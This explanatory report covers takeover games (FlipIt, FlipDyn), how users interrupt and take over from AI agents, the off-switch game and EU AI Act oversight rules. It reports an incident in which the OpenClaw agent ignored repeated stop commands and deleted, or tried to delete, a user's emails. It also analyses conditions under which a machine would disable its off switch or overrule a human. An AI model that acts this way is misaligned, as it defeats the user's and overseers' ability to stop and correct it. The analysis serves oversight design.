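The cockpit door already combined a delay with a kind of appeal. After someone entered the emergency code, the pilots had 15 seconds to object, and their objection was final. Designers could have made the objection temporary by allowing only one five-minute lock. If the co-pilot had selected LOCK just after the first buzz, the keypad would have started working again about 95 seconds before the crash. The captain could then have entered the emergency code, waited 15 seconds, and had about 80 seconds left to get in and take control. But hijackers who had forced an attendant to reveal the code would also have needed to wait only five minutes.

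### FlipIt, a game of repeated takeovers

The hostile takeovers discussed so far have been single events. In computer security, an attacker and an owner may take control from each other many times, often without the other knowing. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modeled this contest as a mathematical game. Several of them worked at the security company RSA, which had suffered a targeted attack in 2011, according to *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game.

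A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can make a move to take control at any time. Neither immediately sees the other's moves, so the defender may believe an account is secure after the attacker has taken it. Each player's payoff is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for each move they make.

The simplest version has both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose that the defender moves d times a day and the attacker a times, and that the attacker moves at least as often. Between two of the attacker's moves, the chance that the defender moves is d/a. When the defender does move, it is on average halfway through the interval, so the defender then has control for the remaining half. The defender's share of the time is therefore

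d / (2a), if d ≤ a

By the same reasoning, if the defender moves more often, the attacker's share is a / (2d) and the defender's is

1 − a / (2d), if d ≥ a

(*BG-FlipIn* (2025) gives the first share to the attacker, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose a day in control earns either player 1 point, and each move loses the defender 2 points and the attacker 3. Payoffs are in points per day.

| Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender's share of time | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
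|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 25% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 5 days | 10 days | 75% | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 6 days | 9 days | 67% | 0.33 | 0 |

In the second row, the attacker loses money and would do better to stop. But if the attacker stopped, the defender could save money by moving less often, which would make attacking worthwhile again. The third row is an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its pace if the other's stays the same. The attacker has control for a third of the time but spends as much on moves as that control is worth.

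The defender in this game can remove an attacker without detecting the attack, for example by regularly resetting a password. The threat of a reset also limits how much an attack is worth. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) includes a case in which control is valuable to the attacker but not to the defender, so the defender never moves and the attacker gains permanent control with a single move.

However, an attacker who discovered the timetable of regular resets could move just after each one and have control almost all the time. If the defender moved every 5 days, the attacker's payoff would be about 0.4, instead of the loss in the second row. The defender can make this attack harder by varying the intervals. *QFlip* (2019) reports that van Dijk and colleagues found an adaptive strategy that is best against regular opponents and one kind of random opponent, but not always against others. They left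 the design of more general adaptive strategies largely open.

### FlipDyn, for systems that move

*FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) extends the game to physical systems that change over time. This matters because an aircraft under hostile control may get closer to the ground every second, while a password stays the same whoever controls it. At each step, players with opposing goals decide whether to spend energy on taking control. The energy needed can depend on the system's state. For example, a vehicle might be harder to take over at high speed.

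Each player's strategy is a probability of trying to take control at each step. A simplified single step shows why it helps to be unpredictable. Suppose that the defender has control and can pay c to guard it, while the attacker can pay b to try to seize it. An attempt succeeds only if the defender is not guarding, and a success costs the defender L. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the attacker's spending counts as a gain for the defender. If L is greater than both b and c, then in equilibrium

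P(attack) = c / L

P(guard) = 1 − b / L

With L = 10, b = 4 and c = 2, the attacker tries in 20 per cent of steps and the defender guards in 60 per cent. The attacker would always succeed if the defender never guarded, but would stop trying if the defender always guarded, and the guarding would then be wasted. Halving the cost of guarding would halve how often the attacker tries without changing how often the defender guards.

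In the full game, L is the difference between the future losses under each player's control, so the players have to work backwards from the last step. For systems whose state is a single number, with linear motion and quadratic costs, Banik and Bopardikar found that the equilibrium probabilities do not depend on the state. For more complex systems, they had to approximate. *FlipDyn with Control* (2023) also lets the players choose how to steer while they have control. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, 2024) covers networks of connected systems, where taking over one gives access to others. The cooperative model of Banik and Hovakimyan grew out of this work.

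### What the games leave out

FlipIt measures success by the share of time in control, which suits an attacker who steals data gradually but not one who needs control only once. The final descent took up about 0.02 per cent of the Germanwings co-pilot's 919 flying hours, so a defender who had control for the rest would have scored almost perfectly by FlipIt's measure. FlipDyn can represent this danger better by assigning a very high penalty to states from which the system cannot recover, but somebody has to set that penalty.

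Both games also assume that expected losses deter attackers. In FlipIt, an attacker who expects to lose more than control is worth stops playing. A person who intends to die in the attack may not care about losses, so the defender would have to make the attack impossible, or at least too slow to succeed.

The basic games also leave out the rightful user. Resetting a password every five days may keep an intruder out, but it also locks out an owner who has forgotten the new one. Adding a penalty for each false lockout would make frequent resets less attractive. FlipIt also gives one player full control at a time, which excludes systems such as Guardrails that share control between pilot and machine.

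The players' roles are also fixed from the start, with one player defending and the other attacking. *BG-FlipIn* adds insiders, but in a real system it may be unclear which role a person has. The Germanwings co-pilot, for example, was one of the two people defending the aircraft until the captain left the cockpit.

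## Control handed between AI agents and their users

Unlike a car or an aircraft, a software agent can often stop and wait. A browser agent, for example, can pause halfway through a shopping order while its user decides what to do. Users therefore seldom face the time pressure that makes takeovers hard for drivers. But agents work quickly and often out of sight, and some of their actions cannot be undone.

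### Asking, interrupting and taking over

An agent can start a transfer of control by asking before it acts. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Billings called this kind of arrangement management by consent, and worried that people would consent without thinking. The programmer Simon Willison calls that problem confirmation fatigue. He doubts that clicking "OK" every few steps makes anyone safer, and prefers a mode in which software approves actions on the user's behalf.

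The user can start a transfer in two ways. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguished interruption from takeover. A user who interrupts an agent pauses or stops it. A user who takes over works in the agent's place, for instance by typing into its browser window or doing one step of its plan. In terms of the switches Lu and colleagues drew for cars, interruption turns the machine's switch off, and takeover also turns the human's switch on.

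Some agents also have a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks and email. In this mode, OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, requires the user to supervise it and stops taking its regular screenshots, which protects the user's privacy. However, the user only has to be present. Feng and colleagues compare this to Tesla's driver assistance, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't ensure that they pay attention.

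### Actions already under way

Feng and colleagues point out that designers must decide whether an agent interrupted partway through a task should abort at once, finish the current step or roll back what it has done. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 files to a new folder and the user stops it after 600. Aborting leaves the files split between two folders. Finishing the step keeps them together, but does more of what the user may have objected to. Rolling back is usually what the user wants, but it requires a record of every move.

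Claude Code keeps only a partial record of its changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves a checkpoint at each user prompt, and the user can later rewind the files to that point. But checkpoints cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. If the agent edits one file with those tools and deletes another with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a user who interrupts and rewinds can undo the edit but not the deletion. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work.

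In the real coding sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), shell commands made up more than 45 per cent of agents' actions, although many of these commands only list or read files. Anthropic recommends also keeping a permanent history of the files in a version control system.

File history cannot recall an email that an agent has sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. If software could reliably recognise these actions, it could ask for approval only for them, and users would have far fewer requests to answer.

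### An agent that ignored the stop command

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that she said the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long conversation to make room for more. The agent then kept going despite repeated commands to stop. PC Gamer (2026) quotes her post saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

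It is unclear how many of the Meta AI director's emails the OpenClaw agent deleted. According to the database, the agent tried to delete her emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds.

Yue's account suggests two design faults. Her approval rule was apparently just a sentence in the conversation, so it was lost when the software shortened the conversation. A permission setting enforced outside the model would have stayed in place. The stop command also seems to have relied on the agent to follow it, when the agent was already failing to follow instructions. Shutting the agent down on its host computer did not rely on the agent.

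### How often users interrupt and agents ask

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code stopped to ask a question and how often users interrupted it. Each turn began with a user's prompt and ended when the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users by their 750th session.

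Anthropic infers that with experience, users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which Billings would have called management by exception. This is plausible, but experience may not be the cause. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions probably already differed from those who gave up after ten. Users who approve each action can also stop the agent by refusing, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

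Most interruptions look more like ordinary supervision than emergencies. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. When the agent stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and in 11 per cent of cases it did so to seek approval for an action.

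On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In sessions that developers had chosen to make public, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than agents asked for clarification.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | February to September 2026 |
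| Turns in which users interrupted Claude Code | 5 per cent for new users, about 9 per cent for experienced ones | 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote |
| How often Claude Code asked for clarification | More often than users interrupted, especially on complex tasks | In 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns |
| Main weakness | Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules kept researchers from reading them | Only volunteers took part, and sessions whose output the user abandoned are missing |

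The two groups may have counted questions differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the agent's stops with a tool that Claude Code uses to present questions. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions asked in ordinary text. Their users may also have been unusual, since about 16 per cent of sessions came from the company that makes the logging software. Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

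Users corrected the agent far more often after a turn than during one. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify prompts, and it labelled about 46 per cent as corrections, rejections or reports of failure, though they warn against relying on these labels. Interruptions were unusually common after the agent had finished a plan but before it began to carry it out. The tool that marks this point accounted for 0.1 per cent of all actions but 14.7 per cent of the last actions before an interruption. Some of these interruptions may have been refusals of the plan. This is a good time to object because none of the plan has to be undone.

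### Handing the task back

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after people take over. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or replace at any step. On the ten tasks that everyone did, people performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps per task. They stepped in to correct mistakes, enforce preferences they had not mentioned, or deal with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas.

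Guo and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 20 participants into four groups by how they took control from an agent and gave it back. They set the number of groups themselves, so it is not a finding. Some participants stepped in early and regularly gave control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated agents with these predictions 36.8 per cent more useful.

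An agent that gets control back needs to know what has changed. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, an expert can take over to correct a serious error, and the agent then continues from the state the expert left. According to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), CowPilot, the system Guo and colleagues used, also gives the agent a history of the user's actions. This history can help if, for example, a price filter has disappeared from a shopping page, because the page alone does not show whether the user removed it on purpose or the site reset it.

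Agents also have trouble adapting when users change their instructions during a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks. In each test a simulated user interrupted about 60 per cent of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded within 30 further actions in about 55 per cent of tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, in about 23 per cent. Most successes came within the first ten of these actions.

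These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The uninterrupted comparison runs did not include the new information, so they do not show how many failures came from the change of plan and how many came from tasks that were too hard for the model anyway.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

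- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then allows the action or switches the machine off.

Suppose an agent is about to book a non-refundable flight. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is the flight the user wants, which would be worth 10 to the user, and a 30 per cent chance that it is the wrong one, which would cost the user 20. If the user can tell which it is and chooses accordingly, the expected values are:

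Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting, which is the expected loss the user prevents by stopping the wrong booking (0.3 × 20). If the agent were certain that the flight was right, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, and the agent would gain nothing by letting the user decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice reveals which it is. A coin toss would reveal nothing, so if one decided whether the booking went ahead, waiting would be worth 0.5, half as much as acting at once.

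### When the human makes mistakes

The gain shrinks if the human sometimes chooses wrongly. Let p be the chance that the action is good, G the benefit if it is, L the loss if it is bad, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong choice. As long as acting is better than switching off, the gain from waiting is

(1 − p) × L × (1 − e) − p × G × e

The first part is the harm the human rightly prevents, and the second is the benefit the human wrongly blocks. The table uses the same flight, with G = 10 and L = 20.

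| How often the human is wrong | Gain from waiting if the machine is 70 per cent sure | Gain from waiting if it is 95 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 per cent | 5.35 | 0.48 |
| 10 per cent | 4.70 | −0.05 |
| 20 per cent | 3.40 | −1.10 |
| 50 per cent | −0.50 | −4.25 |

The unsure machine does better by waiting for the human's decision as long as the human is wrong less than about 46 per cent of the time, while for the confident machine the limit is about 9.5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge.

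Their own model of human error is more forgiving than a fixed error rate, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, the user would refuse the right flight 27 per cent of the time but allow the wrong one only 12 per cent of the time, and the machine that is 70 per cent sure would still gain 3.4 by waiting.

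The game gives some support to the view that a machine may overrule a failing human, but it also shows that an overconfident machine may act when waiting would be better. Suppose the machine puts its chance of being right at 95 per cent when the evidence supports only 70, and the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The machine would calculate a small loss from waiting and act at once, giving up an expected gain of 4.7. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine that is too unsure of what people want is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

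Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational. Uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

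The original game covers a single decision and has no penalty for asking. If each question reduced the user's payoff by 1 through lost time and attention, the machine that was 95 per cent sure would gain nothing by asking even a perfect judge. Many questions could also tire the user and raise e, which is how confirmation fatigue would appear in the model. The game also makes the user the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn what the user wanted another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide.

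The game describes the incentives of an idealised machine, and current agents do not necessarily weigh questions this way. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

### When the service shuts out the user

Some AI services can also refuse their users. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end a conversation in its chat service if a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests. It described this mainly as a precaution in case the models' own welfare matters. The user can't send more messages in that conversation, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation when somebody might be at risk of harming themselves or others. Ending a conversation by mistake does little harm, since the user can get round the lockout in seconds.

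Restrictions on dangerous cyber work are harder to reverse. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it might send requests that looked like suspicious cyber activity to an older, less capable model. A wrongly flagged user could seek full access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Rerouting requests does less harm than suspending an account because the user can keep working, so OpenAI can justify it on weaker evidence.

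Most of the errors are likely to affect the people the service least wants to stop. Someone testing their own company's network for weaknesses makes many of the same requests as someone planning to break in. An identity check can clear the tester, but it takes time, which matters if an attack is under way. The company that flagged the user also decides whether to restore access, so the user cannot overrule a mistake.

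### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. These include systems used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary coding or shopping agent is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

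- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Because the system must stop in a safe state, a button that only aborts at once is not enough if aborting would leave work already under way in a dangerous condition. The right to reverse an output helps less once the output has had effects, for example when an applicant has already received a rejection letter. The article gives these powers to the overseers, who usually work for the organisation using the system, and not to the job applicant.

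Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action. That fits Anthropic's argument that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than prescribe particular steps. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in light rules, but its data on experienced users suggest that many would stop approving each action if they could. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

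These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products.
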